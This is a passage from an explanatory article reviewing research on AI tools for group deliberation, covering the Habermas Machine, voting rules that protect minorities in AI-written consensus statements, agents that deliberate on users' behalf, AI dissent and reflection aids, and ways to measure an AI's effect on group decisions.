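The second model predicts that Maya and Luke will rank the drafts in this order and that Joan will rank them in reverse. "All elections" beats each of the others 2–1, so it wins. Joan then objects that it ignores whether 16-year-olds know enough about politics. The first model writes new drafts, one of which would lower the voting age only after schools start teaching politics to everyone. If Maya and Joan prefer this version and Luke prefers the original, the new version wins 2–1.

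### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other five preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals. This test had no round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

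In a separate assessment, 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued a statement more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine made some revisions without using them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

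Groups were also less divided afterwards. The agreement score is the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

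A further 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups did not become less divided. This suggests that reading other people's views isn't enough to reduce division. But these people couldn't reply to one another either, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a live discussion. It also doesn't show that the mediator has to be an AI, because members' views converged to a similar degree when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

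Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Good arguments could produce consistent shifts like these, but so could a biased model that writes every group's statements. The researchers found no significant relationship between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved. This is some evidence against bias, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

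### Weight in the text and changes of mind

The finding about how much the group statement reflected the minority's position is easy to confuse with the finding about which way people's own views moved. The minority here is the smaller side when members said whether they agreed or disagreed with a proposal.

To study the text, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated each statement's position as a weighted average:

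statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight w in the first statements was also 0.29. It rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. The criticisms moved the text towards the minority, but it stayed closer to the majority.

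This measure covers only which side a statement leans towards. A vague statement that took no side would score near zero and so appear to give the minority a weight of 0.5, even if it included none of the minority's reasons. The figures are also averages, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group, as Chooi and colleagues point out.

Members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26% of the time, depending on the set of groups. If everyone had been equally likely to change sides, the minority would have grown more often, because the majority has more members who could switch. The fall in division partly reflects the majority's growth, since the researchers' score usually rises when a majority grows.

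The final opinions therefore show some majority amplification, while the revised text shows the opposite. It is still uncertain why opinions moved towards the majority. The statement, though a compromise, may still have been on the majority's side, so a minority member who came to agree with it would change sides, while a majority member would only become more moderate. But then groups whose statements leaned further towards the majority should have moved further too, and Tessler and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

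### What the voting rule gives a minority

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the machine to see which mattered. The simulated election contributed most to members' approval of the statements, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026). They call the voting rule a "transparent lever" that designers could adjust to amplify minority voices.

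The table shows how much Maya, Luke and Joan might like each draft on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Maya | Luke | Joan | Average | Least satisfied member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All elections | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Local first | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Trial | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 5 |

The Schulze method picks "all elections" because it uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it doesn't account for how little Maya and Luke would lose by accepting "local first". Choosing the highest average gives "local first", and choosing the draft that the least satisfied member likes best gives "trial". Joan's influence therefore depends on the rule, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

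Rules that use scores reward exaggeration. If the group chose by average, Joan could make "trial" win by giving it 10 and the other drafts 0. These rules also assume that a 7 from Joan means the same as a 7 from Luke. The Habermas Machine avoids both problems by using rankings, although people can still misrepresent their opinions in other ways.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a way to help the least satisfied member while the statement is being written. A model of each member scores the possible next words, and a search procedure looks for the statement with the highest score from whichever member likes it least. The worst-off member's score was higher than with the Habermas Machine, but the scores came from models and may not match what real members would think.

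Blair and Larson also consider choosing a statement by lottery, with odds that give each part of the group influence in proportion to its size. If Maya, Luke and Joan cared only about their first choices, "all elections" would have a two-thirds chance of being chosen and "trial" a one-third chance. The lottery is fair before the draw, but Joan may still end up with a statement she rejects.

Chooi and colleagues propose giving minorities a limited veto instead. Under their standard, the proportional veto core, a group can block a draft if its members all prefer enough of the other drafts. A group with 30% of the members must prefer more than 70% of all drafts, and a group with 60% more than 40%. With 16 drafts, Joan could block the five she liked least, and Maya and Luke together could block up to ten. At least one draft always survives, and members can find one by taking turns striking out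 the drafts they like least.

They illustrate the difference with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Suppose everyone considers the neutral statements interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method would choose the insult. Under the proportional veto core, the minority could block it, because they prefer the other 99% of the statements.

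One drawback of the veto is that a third of the group can block the draft the other two-thirds like best, even for a poor reason. The protection also depends on which drafts the model writes. If 15 of the 16 drafts would lower the voting age everywhere, Joan's five vetoes won't help her much. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes a compromise in which small groups get veto power in proportion to their size, but groups close to half the members get nearly the power of a majority.

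In tests by Chooi and colleagues, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of their standard. Models asked to write a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but did much worse when poorly matched to the population. ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences, so the tests show how the rules behave but not how often real groups would face the problem.

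### Several statements instead of one

A group that can't agree on one statement could publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework that uses language models to write a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, traditionally deals with fixed lists of candidates, but in this framework any possible statement can be a candidate.

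Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The set satisfies the guarantee if it is possible to match each person to one of its statements, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group exists for which all of the following are true:

1. The group has at least n/k members.
2. Some possible statement, whether or not it is in the set, would give every member of the group a satisfaction of at least θ.
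3. Every member of the group is matched to a statement that gives them a satisfaction below θ.

This must hold for every value of θ. For example, with 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members. If all 20 would rate some possible statement "excellent", at least one of them must be matched to a statement they would rate at least that highly.

The guarantee protects at least one member of such a group, but not necessarily the other 19. It doesn't apply to a group of 19, or to 20 people who can't agree on any statement. In the cycle-lane example, it would apply to the three residents who spotted the problem with the kerb only if the council published at least 100 statements for its 300 residents.

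Fish and colleagues' method builds the set one statement at a time. It searches for a statement and a group of n/k people, chosen so that the least satisfied person in the group likes the statement as much as possible. It adds the statement, removes those people, and repeats the search with the remaining people. Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting set always meets the guarantee if the model finds the best statement each time and predicts everyone's satisfaction perfectly.

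Real models do neither. When GPT-4o predicted how people would rate statements about abortion on a seven-point scale, it was off by 0.93 points on average. The method still worked well in a pilot. The researchers collected 100 US residents' views on abortion, used them to produce five statements, and matched each statement to one of five equal-sized groups in a new sample of 100 people. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

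The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the guarantee to imperfect models and to a limit on total length. The guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. The paper also explains why the matching has to be balanced. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a set with one statement for each side represents everybody but makes the sides look equal. Balanced matching gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words. Dividing space in proportion to group size leaves very small groups almost no room.

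A set of statements can show a council what residents think, but it can't serve as their joint position. Proportional methods are also of little use when only one opinion can be selected. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared ways of selecting opinions that people had written for the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly. Proportional rules generally represented people better than ranking opinions by engagement, but ranking by engagement did better when the researchers selected a single opinion.

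### Is consensus the right goal?

Some political theorists think the Habermas Machine's main problem is its aim, which no voting rule can fix. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it treats agreement as the necessary result of deliberation. He thinks people should also be able to end a discussion by recognising that their positions are irreconcilable. He adds that decisions should remain open to challenge, and that a machine whose success depends on agreement discourages this.

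He also objects to how little the members do. They write and vote in private, so they never have to defend a claim to someone who disagrees. The machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. In the experiments, a model also proposed the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so the members had no control over the agenda. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could choose its own questions for the machine.

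Both he and Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, argue that the Habermas Machine fits poorly with Habermas's ideas. Tessler and colleagues cite Habermas for the proposal that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The critics read Habermas as requiring people to enter a discussion open to reaching agreement, but not as making agreement its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's position as a concern for communicative autonomy, which people lose if they can't contest how a system represents them. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues more broadly against treating democratic problems as ones that technology can solve.

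Tessler and colleagues address several of these points in their 2026 paper, but it isn't a direct reply. They first presented it at a workshop in April 2025, and they mention neither critic. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what they personally believe. A statement could therefore say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also describe the machine's statements as non-binding proposals for people to revise, approve or reject.

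This answers part of the criticism. The design allows a statement to record a disagreement, and the original paper already allowed for this. But DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, so a frank account of a disagreement wins only if members rank it above a comfortable compromise. In the example, if Maya and Luke prefer "all elections" to a statement that says the group is divided, the winning statement will leave out Joan's dissent.

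The objection about private participation is harder to answer. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never interact may not build trust or empathy, but point out that privacy also frees people from social pressure. Members' views changed during the experiments, so they weren't just registering fixed preferences. But changing your mind after reading a statement doesn't show that you have weighed the arguments against it. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Neighbours who will have to live with a decision for years may need a debate that a committee wording a press release can do without.

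As a compromise, Zaghouani proposes keeping the AI-written drafts but making them easier to contest. Each draft would include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and links from each clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the system would remove the linked contribution, regenerate the statement and compare the clause in the two versions. Members could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would take effect without their approval. Nobody has tested the full design with a group.

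Such checks would matter more in larger groups. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest running the machine at 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could inspect each stage, but a minority could lose repeatedly. If 100 residents share an objection and one of them sits at each table, majority votes could remove the objection from all 100 statements before the second stage.

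### Agents that deliberate for people

Other researchers want to reduce the human role further. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents when Low, Duys and colleagues described it in *HABERMOLT* (May 2026). An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It can then join new deliberations without asking the user, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from these rankings, and the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction.

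Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions from users whom an agent had interviewed about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote equally similar opinions (0.747), and longer user profiles didn't make opinions less alike. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who completed one may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the results suggest that agents partly filled gaps in what they knew about their users with what a language model would typically say.

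This could harm minorities before any vote. If Joan's agent has no information about her view on the voting age and writes a typical opinion for her, neither a veto nor a proportional rule can restore her objection.

Users can correct their agents, and they get a weekly email with an action to check that may have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future, so users have to find and fix old opinions one by one.

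Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement from the agents' opinions. They wanted statements that were representative, meaning that each agent would recognise its user's view, and actionable, meaning specific enough for a policymaker to use. Two small models judged the statements. The table compares Habermolt's own method with a single prompt asking a model to write something specific. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge rated the statement as representing an agent's user better than a basic AI-written summary did.

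| Method | More representative (GPT judge) | More representative (Claude judge) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (GPT judge) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One request to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade specificity against representativeness. This makes sense because naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to reject. But the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statement as much less representative, while the Claude judge's ratings showed only a small difference. The comparison covered ten deliberations, and the users didn't rate the statements.

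The critics' objection about private participation applies even more strongly to Habermolt. Users of the Habermas Machine at least read and criticise the statements, whereas a Habermolt user may not know that a deliberation took place. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as combine them, and that they can't yet tell whether their platform does this.

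## Using AI to support dissent and reflection

A summary or joint statement can include a minority's objection only if somebody raises it. People in the minority often stay quiet, especially when members of the majority have power over them. A model could help by arguing against the majority's view or by passing on a member's objection anonymously. It could also raise arguments that nobody has mentioned, or talk with each member privately before the discussion starts. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but they have measured what people said and how they felt much more often than what groups decided.

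### One junior against three seniors

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI counterarguments with relayed messages. The 96 Korean participants worked in 24 groups of four, with three people playing senior employees and one playing a junior. Each group chose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe, proven option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. The junior's bonus also appeared to depend on the seniors, which made disagreeing with them seem risky, but everyone actually received the same pay.

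Each group had one 20-minute discussion without AI and one with it. In the discussion with AI, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument or question after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors knew that an AI was taking part, but not that it could relay messages. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

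| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI offered only counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied than they did without AI, and about as safe. In interviews, participants said the AI had made the atmosphere more open, and one said it had also made them reconsider the seniors' point of view. Juniors also rated the diversity of opinions higher, by about one point, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the AI broadened the discussion comes mainly from the interviews.

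Juniors who could send private messages felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than they did without AI. They typed about 23% more, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings hardly changed in either version.

The main reason seems to be that juniors watched seniors ignore their arguments. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When seniors ignored a counterargument that the AI had generated itself, the junior had less reason to take it personally. Some juniors also disliked waiting for the AI's next turn, found its paraphrase too formal, or worried about who would be responsible if a relayed message changed the decision. The experiment can't separate these causes, and only 12 juniors used each version of the AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*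 draws on the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors edit the paraphrase and choose when to post it. They also suggest that groups respond to each of the AI's counterarguments before they vote. They did not test either change.

### How relaying a view can expose its author

In a small group, the fact that somebody disagrees can be enough to identify who wrote an anonymous message. If three managers have each praised the safe candidate in the chat and an anonymous message then objects, the junior is the only member left who could have written it. Paraphrasing the message doesn't help, because the managers can still work out the author by elimination. The content can also give the author away, for example if the message mentions a problem on a project that only the junior worked on.

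Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing relayed messages with the AI's own counterarguments, so that seniors couldn't tell them apart. But this protects the junior only if the seniors believe that an objection may have come from the AI alone, and that belief also gives them a reason to dismiss it. The protection would probably be weaker in a real product, since everyone would know that members could send private messages. An objection much more specific than the AI's usual questions would then suggest that it came from a person.

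Being identified probably doesn't explain the juniors' low ratings in the experiment, because the seniors didn't know about the private channel. In a workplace where seniors did know, a junior would risk being identified as well as ignored.

### Dissent that nobody holds

An AI that argues against the majority is playing devil's advocate, since nobody in the group has to believe what it says. Research with people suggests that playing devil's advocate works less well than real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award, without knowing that the others' arguments were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher amount than everyone else. Participants heard the same arguments from this member, but learned either that they were the member's true opinion or that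 the experimenter had asked the member to make them.

In earlier research, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Real dissenters were more effective than devil's advocates, even when people knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position. One possible reason, from the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending.

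The AI in Lee and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem. Seniors noticed that its position shifted with the group's consensus, and some saw it as merely contrarian. The minorities Moscovici studied gained influence by being consistent, but an AI can't be consistent if it always opposes the majority's current view. An AI that defended one position throughout might be more persuasive, much as Lee and Lee's lone dissenting agent impressed some participants by seeming independent.

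Artificial dissent can still be useful. According to the same interview in Behavioral Scientist, a dissenter can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority even when the dissenter is wrong. This may be why juniors liked the AI's counterarguments. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior similarly said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone. The paper also hypothesizes that too much challenge overloads a group and lowers its satisfaction.

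A devil's advocate can also improve a group's reasoning but slow its work. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

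A more serious risk is that the AI's objection replaces one that a member holds. Suppose a junior member worries that the favoured contractor treats its staff badly, and the AI objects that the contractor is expensive. The senior members answer the point about cost and feel that they have considered the other side, which may make it harder for the junior member to speak.

### Adding arguments nobody has raised

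A model can widen a discussion without opposing anyone. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* describes ArgumentBot, which added missing arguments to ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare. The researchers first compiled a list of arguments from 66 European experts in politics, academia and civil society. Two, five and eight minutes into each discussion, a language model compared the chat with the list and randomly picked an argument nobody had made. The bot then posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a short explanation written in advance.

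The two experiments included 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, in groups of four or five. The bot appeared either as an ordinary participant or as a moderator, and in the second experiment its name sometimes identified it as an AI. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments that the human members of each group made.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
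| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | – | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | – | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without it. In the second experiment, the increase per person was significant only when the bot was a moderator. The counts exclude the bot's messages but include replies that take up its points. Since the bot introduced three arguments per discussion, the entire gain could come from people repeating them. In one discussion, the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, and a participant replied that AI would have much larger databases. It's unclear how often the bot prompted people to come up with new arguments.

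Disclosing that ArgumentBot was an AI made no significant difference, and the bot still increased the number of arguments. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which the seniors dismissed the AI's messages. One explanation is that ArgumentBot suggested points on a question where nobody had much at stake, while Lee and colleagues' AI challenged a decision that the seniors wanted to make. Lee and colleagues also labelled the AI in every group that had one, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the label mattered.

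The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in three of the four versions with a bot rated the discussion as less representative, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. People in all four versions also felt that members had less opportunity to contribute. The researchers suggest that the bot's points sometimes interrupted the conversation, and that a list of mainstream and expert arguments may have made people with fringe views feel less represented. The bot also doesn't help a member with an unusual objection if that objection isn't on its list.

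### False balance

A bot that chooses missing arguments at random can create false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when they aren't. Suppose a list contains 20 arguments for a policy and 20 against, and a group has already mentioned 12 for and 4 against. Of the 24 missing arguments, 16 are against the policy, so the next one the bot raises has a two-thirds chance of being against it. The bot therefore pushes the discussion towards the list's balance. This helps if the group overlooked good objections, but not if it left objections out because they were weak. A random choice is also as likely to pick a point that one expert made as a point that nearly all of them made.

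An AI devil's advocate can cause the same problem by objecting whenever a group agrees. If four inspections found a bridge unsafe and one found it safe, a committee should probably agree quickly to close it. An AI that responds by defending the fifth inspection gives it far more attention than the evidence justifies. The AI would do better to ask what the fifth inspector saw that the others didn't, and mention that the other four disagreed.

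### Speaking for people who are absent

Some perspectives are missing because the people who hold them aren't in the group. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, built an AI that represents such people with personas, short profiles of typical holders of a view. They sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people to a Dutch climate survey into clusters and had a model write a persona for each cluster. During a discussion, the AI, which ran on DeepSeek-V4, chose the persona most clearly missing from the conversation and worked out what that persona would dispute. It then searched a collection of documents for evidence and posted a card about the persona with counterarguments.

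Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed whether to require homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient and whether to expand wind power in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with the persona AI and the other with a facilitator AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. In each 15-minute discussion, the AI posted every three minutes.

With the personas, most groups' average opinion became more moderate. With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, as in group polarisation. The largest shift was in a group that started with three of its four members against the policy. Students also rated the personas as more helpful than the facilitator for balancing the arguments (5.17 compared with 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, for reducing the pressure to match the group (4.50 compared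 with 3.86).

The personas seem to have kept students from following their group more than they changed anyone's mind. Fewer students moved in their group's initial direction than with the facilitator, but about as many moved against it. With only four groups, however, chance could easily explain the results, which Xia and colleagues call descriptive. Groups' starting opinions also differed between the two conditions. No group talked without AI, so the study can't show whether seeking common ground caused the polarisation or merely failed to prevent it.

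A model can also invent personas based on the conversation. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion and described people who might be affected by what the students discussed, such as the owner of a small local business. The students said this raised perspectives they had missed, and some groups added questions about the cost to small businesses to their list for an expert panel. But one student warned that the tool could stifle diversity by becoming "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

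The student's warning matters because an organiser with a convincing business owner on screen may feel less need to invite a real one. A real owner could correct the group, refuse a compromise or change their mind, while a persona's agreement to a compromise binds no one. Fulay and Roy cite research showing that models predict minority opinions less accurately than other opinions and may caricature the people they imitate.

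Basing personas on a survey gives them some connection to real opinions, but people who didn't answer the survey are still missing. A persona that represents a whole cluster may also leave out the rarest views in it, much as summaries do when they merge similar themes. Personas can also create false balance unless each persona's card shows how many respondents share its view. It might be safer to use the tool to identify whom to invite, and then ask those people what they think.

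### Reflecting before the discussion

An AI that talks to members only before the discussion doesn't have to speak for anyone. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports the largest test of this approach, with 1,173 people in the United States in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, people in 128 of the groups spent seven minutes chatting with a model that prompted them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The model was instructed to stay neutral and keep each reply to two or three sentences.

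People in another 132 groups answered similar questions in writing without AI, and those in the remaining 131 watched an unrelated video. The researchers scored each discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, whose measures include how well people justify their positions, respond to counterarguments and look for agreement. A message that only says "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored high by arguing that police could search recorded footage with a warrant, which would avoid constant surveillance.

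Groups that had reflected with AI scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d) higher than those that had watched the video, which means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected unaided. Unaided reflection had no detectable benefit over the video.

The gains came from the 303 groups whose members started on opposing sides. In those groups, the AI's advantage over the video was 0.38. The 88 groups without opposing views showed no clear difference, but with roughly 30 such groups per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Still, it makes sense that practice in imagining an opponent's reasons would help most in groups whose members disagree.

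One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a Gemini model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found Gemma's scores reliable. Every member of a group also had the same preparation, which some would probably skip in a real meeting.

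Reflection also led people to revise their opinions earlier. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who talked to the AI had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who reflected in writing and 17.4% of those who watched the video. People in the video condition then changed their ratings more during the discussion, and by the end the average total change was about the same in all three conditions. People who had talked to the AI at first reported understanding their opponents' reasons better, but most such differences faded after the discussion.

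During the discussion, the distance between the two members who disagreed most shrank by an average of 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after AI reflection, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. These averages don't show which members moved, so they aren't evidence that reflection preserves minority views. If the minority did most of the moving, better preparation may have helped the majority win them over. But if the majority moved too, the minority may have gained a better hearing.

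Reflection may also soften a minority's position before anyone else hears it. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI asked questions that led people to spell out their reasoning. People with extreme positions became more moderate, though only part of the effect remained after a month. The experiments didn't include group discussion, but the same process could lead a lone dissenter to bring a milder objection to a meeting. That is good if the dissenter found a flaw in their own argument, but if they were right, the group hears a weaker version of a correct objection.

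### Better discussions and actual decisions

The table shows what each of these studies measured.

| Study | What people said | Opinions and feelings | What the group decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Amount written | Safety, satisfaction, workload | Choice of candidate and contractor, with no right answer |
| *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* | Distinct arguments, share of comments | Whether the discussion felt representative | Not measured |
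| Xia and colleagues | Not measured | Opinions on the policy, ratings of the discussion | Not measured |
| Fulay and Roy | Not measured | Ratings of the tool, empathy | Questions for a panel, with no comparison group |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Quality of the discussion | Opinions on the policy, empathy | Not measured |

Xia and colleagues chose not to ask for a decision because they thought requiring agreement could suppress minority views. This is reasonable for a public debate, but a hiring committee has to choose someone. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the AI made little apparent difference. One junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it would be better to decide without AI.

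Alsobay and colleagues' experiment showed that a better discussion doesn't guarantee a better decision. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested did improve decisions, but it did more than play devil's advocate, so the improvement may not have come from the dissent. The juniors' higher satisfaction still matters, since people who feel heard may be more willing to speak next time. But if the seniors' choice never changes, an AI that makes juniors feel better about the process could also make an unequal group look fairer than it is.

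## Measuring what the AI did to the group

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* recommends measuring a group's agreement, decisions, discussion and members' perceptions separately, because a single measure might mislead an evaluator. Members might be satisfied with an assistant that leaves the same people in charge, and a group might agree only because the assistant got a dissenter to give in.

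Suppose the three members of a village hall committee have to divide a grant between a kitchen, a stage and a garden. Nora and Sam each want to give 60% to the kitchen, 30% to the stage and 10% to the garden (60/30/10). Iris wants 20/30/50. All three end at 50/30/20 if they talk without an AI, and at 60/30/10 if they talk with one. The table compares the two discussions on several measures.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
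|---|---|---|
| Agreement (0 to 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Kitchen's share of the grant | 50% | 60% |
| Turns taken by Nora, Sam and Iris | 8, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Inequality of turns (Gini coefficient) | 0.27 | 0 |
| Iris's points that another member took up | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Iris's weight in the decision | 0.25 | 0 |

With the AI in the discussion, Iris had no influence on the result. An evaluator who looked only at agreement and turns would still conclude that the AI had helped, since everyone agreed and spoke equally often.

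### Agreement and the decision itself

The agreement score in the table is the one that Parisi and colleagues used for donations to charity. It is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic originally designed to check whether several people code the same material in the same way:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members' figures for the same project) ÷ (average squared difference between all the figures)

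Before the committee's discussion, the first average is 711 and the second is 750, so α is 0.05. Parisi and colleagues convert α to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100) ÷ 4, which gives 29. Once all members want the same split, whatever it is, the first average is zero and the score is 100.

Alpha can also be misleading when members favour a nearly even split. Suppose Nora wants 34/33/33, Sam wants 33/34/33 and Iris wants 33/33/34. They differ by at most one percentage point on any project, but α is −0.33 and their score is 0. Alpha is low because it compares the members' differences with the differences between projects, which are also tiny here. If all three chose exactly equal shares, the formula would divide zero by zero. An even split is an obvious compromise, so evaluators should also report how far apart members are in percentage points. Parisi and colleagues include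 two such measures as a check.

To find out whether the AI changed the decision, evaluators need similar groups that decided without it:

shift = (final − initial average, with AI) − (final − initial average, without AI)

The committee's initial average for the kitchen is 46.7%, so the shift is 13.3 − 3.3, or 10 percentage points. If evaluators assign groups at random, they can instead compare just the final decisions, but subtracting the initial average corrects for chance differences in what the groups wanted beforehand.

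An average shift of zero doesn't rule out steering, since opposite shifts can cancel out. Evaluators can check whether decisions vary more between groups with the AI than between groups without it, and whether each group moved towards its own initial majority. Comparing decisions with those of unassisted groups doesn't show which were better, but if the task has a right answer, evaluators can compare how often each kind of group finds it.

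### Who speaks, and whose points others take up

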